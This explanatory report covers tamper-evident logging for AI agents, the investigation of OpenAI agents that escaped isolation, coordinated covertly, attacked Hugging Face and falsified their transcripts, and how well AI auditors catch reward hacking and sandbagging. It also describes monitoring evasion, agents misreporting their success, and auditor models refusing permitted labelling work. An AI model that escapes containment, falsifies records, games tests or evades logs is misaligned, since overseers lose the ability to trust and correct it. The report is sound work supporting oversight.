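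The reported detection rates need more caution because every entry in the test log belonged to a finished Merkle tree. The log held exactly 10,000 events, and the recorder completed a tree after every 100. Adding the trees let the system catch every edit, deletion and reordering, including changes to the last entry. An entry in an unfinished batch would lack this protection. The local tree also helps only if the intruder cannot rebuild it, so the operator needs the outside anchor or a copy on another machine.

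Brömme offers no measurements but explains that an anchor proves only that a record existed by a certain time, which may be well after the event. If two agents anchor their own records separately, network delays or transaction fees could cause the record of an email being sent to reach the blockchain before the record of its approval, even though the approval came first. In Brömme's design, a controller therefore numbers and links the events before anchoring them. The recorder must also write each event in one fixed format. Otherwise two programs could store the same approval with its fields in a different order and get different hashes, and an honest record would look forged.

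### What a perfect chain leaves open

All these methods protect only entries that already exist, so *Agent Flight Recorder* does not include completeness among its goals. Its linked roots would reveal a missing batch of 100 events, but not an event that was never added to a batch.

Zhao and colleagues prove this limit with a short argument. Suppose a company claims that it authorised every email its agent sent in March, and an auditor has only the log that the agent and its operators wrote. In one case, the agent sent two emails, both authorised and both logged. In a second case, it also sent an unauthorised third email and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, and so are their signatures, hash chains and any anchors made from them. An auditor who follows a fixed rule must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. Accepting the claim would be wrong in the second case and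 rejecting it would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Stronger cryptography cannot change this, because the third email was never logged.

A record from another system can change what an auditor concludes from a log. In a constructed example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The auditor now knows that the log is missing an email, but not why. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The remedy is to have the gateway record which program sent each email.

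A hash chain cannot show whether an entry was accurate when it was written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a harness a hash chain over its own log and making it write inaccurate records in 28 runs. The chain verified in all 28 because the records had not changed since the harness wrote them.

Records can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. Dai and colleagues also ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, because the harness had rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. The records looked complete, and a hash chain would not have revealed the omissions, since it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded.

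### A writer that the agent cannot reach

Signatures and anchors do not protect a log from an agent that can access the signing key or the anchoring program, because the agent can sign altered entries or submit false ones from the start. The agent therefore must not have permission to access the program that writes the log or its keys. The agent's tool calls may add new entries, but the agent should not be able to edit old ones or choose what the program records.

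The gateway in Kodathala follows this principle. It runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, and it writes each entry before the tool call has any effect. Like Aegis, it can log only the calls that pass through it. In tests with two agent systems that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala proposes three remedies: a checking program warns about overlapping tools, a restricted network lets the agent connect only through the gateway, and the gateway keeps all passwords for outside services and uses them only for calls it has approved. The last is the strongest, because an agent that bypasses the gateway has no password to use.

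Dai and colleagues add a second logger at two points that a harness cannot avoid, its exchanges with the model and its actions on the computer. One part of their system logs every request to the model and every reply. Another logs the programs that start and the files that change. A small process copies the harness's own record while the harness is writing it, so a later edit shows up directly. The second log is hash-chained, and a public timestamping service dates its latest entry.

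The researchers then compared the two logs mechanically. An item found only in the outside log suggests the harness left it out, and one found only in the harness's record suggests the harness made it up. The comparison caught all 28 inaccurate records that the harness's own chain had verified. In a harder test, the researchers fixed the rules before running a third company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Network traffic could leave only through the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

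In an earlier test, the results depended heavily on the rules. On records from another model, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. With further exceptions, some written after the researchers had seen the records, it flagged only one clean record. The researchers also gave a model the complete rules and asked it to get false entries past them. It succeeded 35 times in 100. A one-line correction stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also caused false alarms on two of 21 clean records from one harness.

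This is good evidence for using a separate writer, but it has limits. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the falsified records came from the harness or from the researchers' own alterations, so the experiment did not test an agent trying to break out of its restrictions. For some actions, the outside log shows only whether a program reported success or failure, not what it printed. The outside log has to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, though the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much.

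Few developers have adopted anything similar. Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. A second writer also protects the log better against the agent than against the company that runs both. To address that weakness, the researchers compared the outside log with the model provider's own copies of all 708 exchanges with the model in the 84 runs, and every copy matched exactly. An investigator could use such copies to catch a dishonest company, but would need another source if the provider were under suspicion.

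### Deleting data without breaking the chain

Hash chains make it harder to keep full logs while complying with data-protection law. If the bicycle company has to erase an email at a customer's request, deleting the log entry that contains it breaks the chain.

The usual way to allow erasure is to keep the content out of the chain. The company encrypts the customer's email, stores it separately and puts only its hash in the log. To erase the email, the company destroys the encryption key. Nobody can then read the email, but the hash stays in the log, so the chain still verifies. Kodathala's gateway does something similar, but clears the encrypted content itself. It leaves the entry in the log and adds a new one to record the erasure, so an auditor can tell an authorised deletion from a cover-up.

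A key is hard to destroy if it can be regenerated from another key. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each batch of events has a key derived from a master secret, and each event has a key derived from its batch key. This lets the company give an auditor the keys for three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But destroying an event's key erases nothing while the key can be regenerated from the batch key, so the paper calls for destroying or replacing the batch key. By the paper's own formula, the batch key can also be regenerated from the master secret, so an effective deletion would have to deal with that secret too. The company must also find every backup of the keys.

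Information left in the log may still be personal data. An entry that shows when the company wrote to the holder of booking 4471 can identify someone even if the email is gone. A hash can also reveal short or predictable content. If an erased field held a four-digit booking number, anyone with the hash can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Designers can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, then destroying that value along with the content. *Agent Flight Recorder* does not claim that erasing keys satisfies European data-protection law, and says that compliance depends on the jurisdiction, what the remaining data can be linked to, and the company's retention rules.

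After an erasure, an auditor can still use the log to prove that a manager approved draft 12, but can't prove what refund the draft offered unless the company logged the amount as a separate field. Ojewale and colleagues similarly suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping the full text in a store that fewer people can open.

Some systems delete old entries outright when their retention period ends. KYA's verifier reports the resulting gap at the start of a chain as a "clean cut" rather than as tampering. This is sensible for routine deletion, but the auditor should ask for independent proof of when and why the company made the cut, since somebody may have wanted to remove the first entries of a run.

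### Whether a blockchain adds anything

A company can anchor its log with a timestamping service, with a public log like those for website certificates, or on a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* argues for a blockchain by pointing to disputes between organisations. Suppose one firm's agent delegates a task to another firm's agent, and the result harms a customer. Each firm distrusts the other's records, and they never agreed on a neutral log keeper. If one of them anchored its log on a public blockchain, anyone with the relevant records and proofs can check them against the anchor, even if the firm has gone out of business.

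Cost is no longer much of an objection to anchoring. At the fees the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring the same events in batches of ten on the cheaper network would cost $22.95.

The independence is only partial. Many of the cheaper networks rely on a single operator to order transactions, although users can go through the main blockchain if that operator refuses them. An auditor also has to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm's recorder, which the firm publishes elsewhere. The records themselves are not on the blockchain, so if the firm loses or withholds them, the auditor has a hash but nothing to compare it with.

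The researchers did not test their system against a timestamping service or an independent log. They accept that a hash chain on storage that allows no overwriting is enough for a company's internal audits. They also accept that a public log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where both sides have agreed on an auditor. Brömme agrees that these could replace the blockchain if someone outside the agents' environment runs them. For most companies, then, the blockchain adds little over an independent operator, and using two unconnected operators would reduce the risk from one of them colluding or closing down. The blockchain does have an advantage for parties that could not have agreed on an operator beforehand, but at least one of them must have been anchoring its log before the dispute began.

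## How investigators tested the records of the Hugging Face incident

A company has to set up hash chains, anchors and separate loggers before an incident. Investigators who arrive afterwards have to use whatever records exist and judge how far to trust them. In the summer of 2026, three researchers had to do this for agents that had tried to falsify their own records.

In early July, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used flaws in it to get online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent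 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The same belief led many agents to try to falsify their transcripts, and some succeeded. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and four days later OpenAI discovered that its agents had carried it out.

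### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and brought them back twice in August, for six days in all. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

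OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but it agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms.

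These dates left out much of the agents' activity. Agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, and between July 13 and 19 they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from July 7 or later, and some of the older evidence no longer existed. On July 4, heavy agent activity took down Artifactory, and when OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, the rebuild cleared the earlier message board. The leaders of the repair didn't know about the board, so they had no reason to save a copy.

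### Two records of the same events

On July 20, OpenAI copied the part of Artifactory that served as the main message board. This copy was one of the investigators' two main sources. It held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz", the prefix that agents put on their messages. Most of these were fragments of files, because an agent had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of entries to post it. Together, the fragments and other "zz" entries made up over 70,000 messages and files. Some messages might have lacked the prefix, so the investigators went through the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher. Those entries did not look like deliberate communication.

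The other source was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Because there was so much text and little time to read it, the investigators had AI models do most of the searching.

Different programs produced the board and the transcripts, so each could expose gaps in the other, as the two logs did in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. But OpenAI held both records, and the investigators could only request data, not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. The comparison therefore offers little protection against a dishonest company.

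Investigators could also check a few facts against a record outside OpenAI's control. Hugging Face reported that it shut the agents out on July 13, and the transcripts show the agents losing access on that date.

### Tracing a hundred messages

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, asked for more, and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Reading a set chosen this way doesn't reveal how many relevant transcripts are missing, and the set can easily look complete because every transcript in it is relevant.

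To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched for the same fifteen more thoroughly and traced six, so a failed search did not always mean a missing transcript. OpenAI then took 2,000 random messages, narrowed them down to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%, which meant that about 70% of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts the investigators had been studying.

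OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the rule was to select every ExploitGym run from July 7 to 13 whose transcript contained the location of the message board. An outsider can understand this simple rule and work out what it might miss, which is much harder with a list of suspicious keywords.

With this larger set, the investigators drew another 100 random messages, excluding file fragments. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote the message. For six more they identified the agent but not the action, and for one they found neither. Their detailed breakdown lists seven messages with a known agent but no matching action, so it probably counts one twice. Three of the messages without a matching action appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, which suggests that those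 transcripts are cut short. Two others came from an agent whose container, the isolated environment in which it ran, had reset. A reset returns an agent to an earlier state and wipes the latest part of its transcript, but its messages stay on the board. This agent later noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some of its own messages.

The board held tens of thousands of messages, but its size hardly affects how much a random sample of 100 can show. Suppose the investigators had traced all 100. If 3% of all messages had no author in the transcripts, a random sample of 100 would include none of those messages only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). If the share were 5%, this would happen about 0.6% of the time. Tracing all 100 would therefore mean that the true missing share was probably under 3%.

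Investigators found no author for one of the 100 messages in the real sample, which raises this limit to about 4.7%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample supports "over 95%", and "well" is a reasonable guess because the other 99 messages had known authors.

They also estimate that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the activity, because so many are missing a piece. The sample alone is consistent with anything from about 86% to 97%. The transcripts' coverage of agents is very good, which is what matters for identifying the agents that took part. But even if no transcript shows a particular act, an agent could still have done it, because the act could be in the missing tenth.

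A separate estimate put the losses from resets at 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which fits the sample. The direct calculation gave 7.5% of running time. The investigators believe the higher figure overstates the lost activity, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers have to take the lower figure on trust.

The sample also covers only activity that left a message on the main board. Agents communicated elsewhere in Artifactory and through outside services too. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. In September, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe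 OpenAI knew about this by June, so many of the posts may be older than the period under investigation. Whatever their age, even a larger sample from the main board would not have included them.

### Putting times on the actions

The transcripts listed each agent's actions in order, but gave only approximate times for the start and end of a run. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover a timestamp for every action with the time and computing power available. Without these timestamps, the investigators could not tell which of several hundred agents working in parallel had done something first.

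They therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions between two such moments evenly. In an invented example, if an agent saw 14:00 and then, forty steps later, 14:20, they would date the tenth step to 14:05. But if the first step was a program that ran for fifteen minutes, the tenth step really happened at about 14:16.

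To measure such errors, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 trials, half the errors were under roughly 12 seconds, 99.8% were under five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours. These results make the method look more accurate than it is, because clock readings tend to come in clusters, and a hidden reading in the middle of a cluster is easy to estimate.

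The investigators also needed to check the times against a source other than the agents' own clock readings. They chose 20 actions, ten with a clock reading and ten between readings, whose times they had estimated. OpenAI then looked up the exact times. The readings were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but the sample is so small that, by the same arithmetic as before, up to a quarter of all estimates could still be badly wrong.

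Wijk and colleagues expect that some of their reconstructed times are off by hours, mostly near the beginning or end of a run. One apparent case of falsification seemed to predate the message board. They think the transcript was out of order, the time was wrong, or the case was not falsification. The times are accurate enough to follow the attack from day to day, but not to show that one agent was a few minutes ahead of another.

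### Looking for altered entries

To check the board, the investigators searched the transcripts for agents trying to change or delete messages. They found no attempt that succeeded, and agents had little to gain from tampering. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that matters, but they cannot rule it out, mainly because of when the board was copied. By July 19, agents had administrator access to a cluster of computers that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days, so they could not check for deletions in that period.

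Agents had a much stronger motive to alter transcripts, because they thought the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 successful falsifications, and estimate that a little over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to recognise. They also looked for subtler falsification and for transcripts with many false entries, but found neither.

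A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when OpenAI's software recorded them. The agents' written reasoning was more useful, because it often described what they were trying to do. The investigators also scanned for agents that manipulated this reasoning to fool the scorer, and found no evidence that any had.

An earlier scan for deception had missed the false entries. The investigators found them while following up on its results, and only then ran a scan designed to find tampering. It is hard to know what the later scans missed. Investigators could measure this by planting known alterations among the real transcripts and counting how many the scan detects.

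Many agents also wanted to delete or rewrite existing entries. The investigators found no evidence that any succeeded, though again they could not rule it out. Agents did edit some log files that they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts OpenAI kept, because a different mechanism recorded those. Keeping that mechanism out of the agents' reach seems to have worked here, at least until July 13.

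The tracing test also suggests that widespread deletion of long stretches of transcript is unlikely. An agent that had deleted a long stretch would probably have left messages on the board with no matching action. Of the 100 sampled messages, 93 had a matching action, and truncated transcripts and resets account for most of the others. But an agent could have removed a single compromising step without touching any of its messages, and the test would not have detected that.

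### Whether large-scale tampering could have gone unnoticed

Wijk and colleagues accept that an agent could have tampered with its transcript too well for anyone to notice. But they argue that the experiments they saw were clumsy and fell far short of tampering that removes all evidence of itself. If agents had been attempting that kind of tampering, some attempts should have been more skillful than those experiments but still detectable, and the investigators saw none.

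How the agents worked makes this more convincing. At least a dozen developed falsification methods and nearly a hundred tried them, mostly by sharing results on the board. Failed experiments sometimes disabled or crashed an agent's run. To succeed undetected, an agent would have had to make a large advance alone, without visible failures and without telling the others. The investigators saw no message announcing such a success, though they say they did not search the board thoroughly for one. Anyone with a copy of the board could still do that search with fairly little effort.

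The absence of intermediate cases is stronger evidence against large hidden tampering if such tampering was likely to leave visible ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator initially puts the chance of large hidden tampering at 10%. Finding no intermediate cases lowers that chance to about 2% if such tampering would have left visible ones 80% of the time, but only to about 7% if it would have left them 30% of the time.

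There is reason to choose a figure nearer the lower one. Resets wiped parts of the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues saw weak signs that agents' own tampering experiments caused some of these resets. A partly successful tampering attempt may therefore be more likely than other activity to fall in the missing tenth.

The period after July 13 is a bigger problem because agents gained far more access to OpenAI's systems over the next six days, which might have let them alter transcripts from the week before. Any intermediate attempts from those six days would be in transcripts that the investigators never received. Their argument about tampering is fairly strong for the period before July 13 but barely applies to the days that followed. If OpenAI had anchored its transcripts every evening, the investigators could have checked for later changes.

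### Who should set the terms

Most critics objected more to the terms of the investigation than to its findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only one week. Three questions in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cover most of the complaints: why OpenAI limited the scope, why it gave the investigators no access to the main model, and why it had not preserved about 10% of the logs. The 10% probably comes from subtracting the investigators' "bit over 90%" from the total. If so, resets caused at least some of the loss, although it is fair to ask why OpenAI's software let a reset wipe the record. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash inquiry in this way.

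The complaints soon reached the US Senate. Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused METR and Redwood any data, and whether the two groups had seen the complete logs of the prompts and of the software that ran the agents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its own report on the incident.

In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued against calling the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the investigators next time. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their data proved insufficient.

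METR is unusually frank about this pressure. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after an incident. They say these concerns influenced their decisions on drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which decisions were affected, but they have one safeguard. The first page states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important without an agreed note, the investigators could have changed this statement to warn readers without revealing what was removed.

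The return visits are also evidence that investigators with limited access can still put pressure on a company. On August 3, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this option because collecting the data would take time. After the tracing test showed how much was missing, OpenAI collected a nearly complete set within days. A report that the investigators had seen only 30% of the relevant activity would have been embarrassing, though OpenAI may have acted out of scientific interest.

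METR had described the access it wanted shortly before this investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to track such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. The table compares METR's main requests with what the investigators got.

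| METR's request | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
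| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, plus time to write |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may be a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would falsify its transcript again under other conditions.

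METR also sees a use for narrower investigations that establish the basic facts quickly, and this one did that. A fuller investigation could start with the transcripts from July 13 to 19. It could also use Hugging Face's forensic analysis, which counted roughly 17,600 automated actions by the intruders over two and a half days. Comparing those actions with the transcripts would test OpenAI's records against evidence that OpenAI had no chance to edit. As far as anyone has reported, its agents had no chance to edit that evidence either.

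## How well AI models audit other agents' transcripts

Even if transcripts are perfect, someone still has to read them. The Hugging Face investigators had six days to go through 1,300 transcripts. If those averaged two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each and about 65 years of full-time work for all of them.

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, running it as agents that directed large trees of subagents. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. The work used up their roughly $400,000 in free credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The analysis was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. They checked what they could by hand, but short excerpts of an agent's reasoning made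 little sense out of context, so they had to rely on much of the analysis without verifying it.

### Errors in the machine-written analysis

The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

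Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face and had described the change falsely. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A second reading by the same model is therefore a weak check, since both readings can share a bias.

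Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie. They also worried that reading transcripts full of agents helping each other might make Sol more inclined to side with those agents.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI. Investigators of large incidents will probably keep using AI auditors, so they need to know how often the auditors are wrong. Measuring this requires transcripts for which people have already worked out the right answer.

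### Testing auditors on labelled transcripts

METR (2025) published one such collection, MALT, which contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs and judged that 1,014 showed no misconduct. Most of the rest show reward hacking or sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way that the task forbids or its designers did not intend. For example, one agent was told to speed up a program that trains a model, but it skipped the training and handed in the original model. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to appear less capable in a test of dangerous skills.

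To test a model as an auditor, METR split each transcript into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk for context, and asked the model for a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a run catches more misconduct but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of runs without misconduct that are flagged. METR estimated that its staff could handle a rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best AI auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

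In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), Hall and Thompson repeated the test a year later with the same prompt, using two of METR's original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

The improvement on reward hacking is hard to interpret. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so METR's 87% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Hall and Thompson also tested GPT-5, METR's best auditor in 2025, so newer models may not explain the whole difference.

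Auditors do best when an agent states its plan openly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 changed a scoring function so that every answer would pass and explained this in its reasoning, and all the auditors flagged it. But Hall and Thompson found less clear-cut cases that the auditors missed, and METR had found that auditors sometimes miss obvious ones. An agent that was supposed to speed up some code instead made the scorer's clock run a thousand times too slowly. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

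### Why the sandbagging figure is probably too high

Almost all the sandbagging in MALT is artificial. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, and collected 1,505 runs. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit the mentions out. For example, it changed "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". Sabotage is easy to detect when the transcript states the intent this openly, so a catch rate of 80% is less impressive if some of the transcripts include such statements.

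When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from auditors, they caught noticeably less sandbagging, but their results on reward hacking hardly changed. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the code an agent submits, while sandbagging may leave only a wrong answer, which could also be an honest mistake. METR looked for natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging and found none. It warns that a skilled sandbagger could imitate a weaker model, and that auditors should not rely on reading transcripts to catch this.

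Comparing many runs could help auditors. A single failure on a chemistry question means little, but an agent that does well in every subject except dangerous chemistry deserves a closer look. Stein, Brown and colleagues argue in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that auditors that judge one trace at a time miss failures visible only across several, and that giving an auditing agent all the traces does not scale to large collections.

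Researchers can also test the model itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that training suspect models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the full performance of those that had been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging. The method also requires access to the model, which outside investigators may not have.

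### Auditors that refuse

Hall and Thompson also tried Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also interfered with Wijk and colleagues' analysis. OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without the filters, which they call crucial to their work.

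Such refusals are understandable, because a transcript of an attack looks a lot like a request for help with one. But they mean that an outside auditor may need a developer's permission to use that developer's best models on the most serious cases. If the auditor is investigating the developer's own agents, the developer can make the audit harder by denying permission, even if it hands over every record.

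### Why most flags are false

MALT contains far more misconduct than ordinary use would, and METR warns that the dataset's proportions don't show how common misconduct is. In ordinary use, where misconduct is rarer, a much larger share of the same auditor's alarms would be false.

Take a million runs in which 1% of agents misbehave, and an auditor that catches 98% of them with a 5% false-positive rate. (The 1% is invented, and the 98% is one reading of "nearly all".)

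| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Innocent | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,300 | 940,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,800 of the 59,300 flags, about one in six, are correct. The auditor wrongly flags only 5% of innocent runs, but there are 99 innocent runs for every guilty one. If a person needs half an hour to check a flag, checking them all would take about 15 years of full-time work, and the auditor would still have missed 200 cases of misconduct.

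A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more misconduct. It may also be hard to set, because METR found that most auditors gave nearly every transcript a score of 0 or 10, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. GPT-5's scores were less concentrated at these two values.

### Estimating how common misconduct is

The same flags can be much more useful for estimating how often agents misbehave. If *p* is the true share of misconduct, the auditor flags 0.98*p* of all runs correctly and 0.05(1 − *p*) wrongly. These add up to the share of runs it flags, which is 0.0593 in the example. Solving for *p* gives

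*p* = (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.01

This correction recovers the 1% without anyone knowing which flags are right. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not feasible when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

However, the formula works well only if the false-positive rate is known precisely. If the auditor flags 6% of innocent runs but the analyst assumes 5%, the estimate comes out at 2.1%, about twice the true figure. If the real rate is 4%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. MALT's 1,014 innocent transcripts are enough to measure a 5% rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points, so an estimate of 1% could mean anything from no misconduct to about 2.4%. The false-positive rate may also differ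 for other kinds of work, because innocent runs that answer customer mail for a bicycle-tour company look very different from innocent runs on software tests.

Having people check a random sample of the flags is safer. If they checked 1,000 of the 59,300, they would find about 165 real cases, which would put the true share of misconduct between roughly 0.9% and 1.1%. At half an hour per flag, the check would take one person about three months. The estimate of misconduct would then not depend on the false-positive rate, and an error in the catch rate would affect it less. If the auditor had caught only 80% of misconduct, the true figure would be about 1.2% instead of 1%.

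Changes in the misconduct rate are also easier to estimate than the rate itself. If the share of flagged runs rises from 5.93% to 6.86% after an update to the agent, misconduct has doubled from 1% to 2%. An error in the assumed false-positive rate largely cancels out in this comparison, as long as the update did not change that rate.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, used AI judges to estimate how often coding agents misbehaved in 8,600 sessions of real work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. Confirming each severe case is very important at rates this low, because a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of innocent sessions could produce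 the same figure even if no agent had misbehaved.

Real use also differs from the benchmark tasks in MALT, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, made up of risky actions that agents took while working for users.

Companies that need to find particular offenders can still use AI auditors to decide what people should read first. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that acted as saboteurs. The automated auditor identified only one of them by itself. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated auditor had scored highest for concerning behaviour. The scores were useful even where the automated auditor's conclusions were wrong, but three saboteurs are too few to show how often this would work.

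### Whether a model can audit its relatives

Hall and Thompson leave open whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company. A model might be lenient towards work it has just done, towards text in a familiar style, or towards agents it recognises as copies of itself or related models. The evidence differs for each kind of leniency.

The clearest evidence concerns how models rate their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions for risk or correctness. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as something they had just done than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared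 as its own action.

This bias also made the models worse at telling good work from bad. In a new conversation, they rated working code above faulty code in about 99% of comparisons. The figure fell to 92% when a model rated code it had written in its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in one response. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

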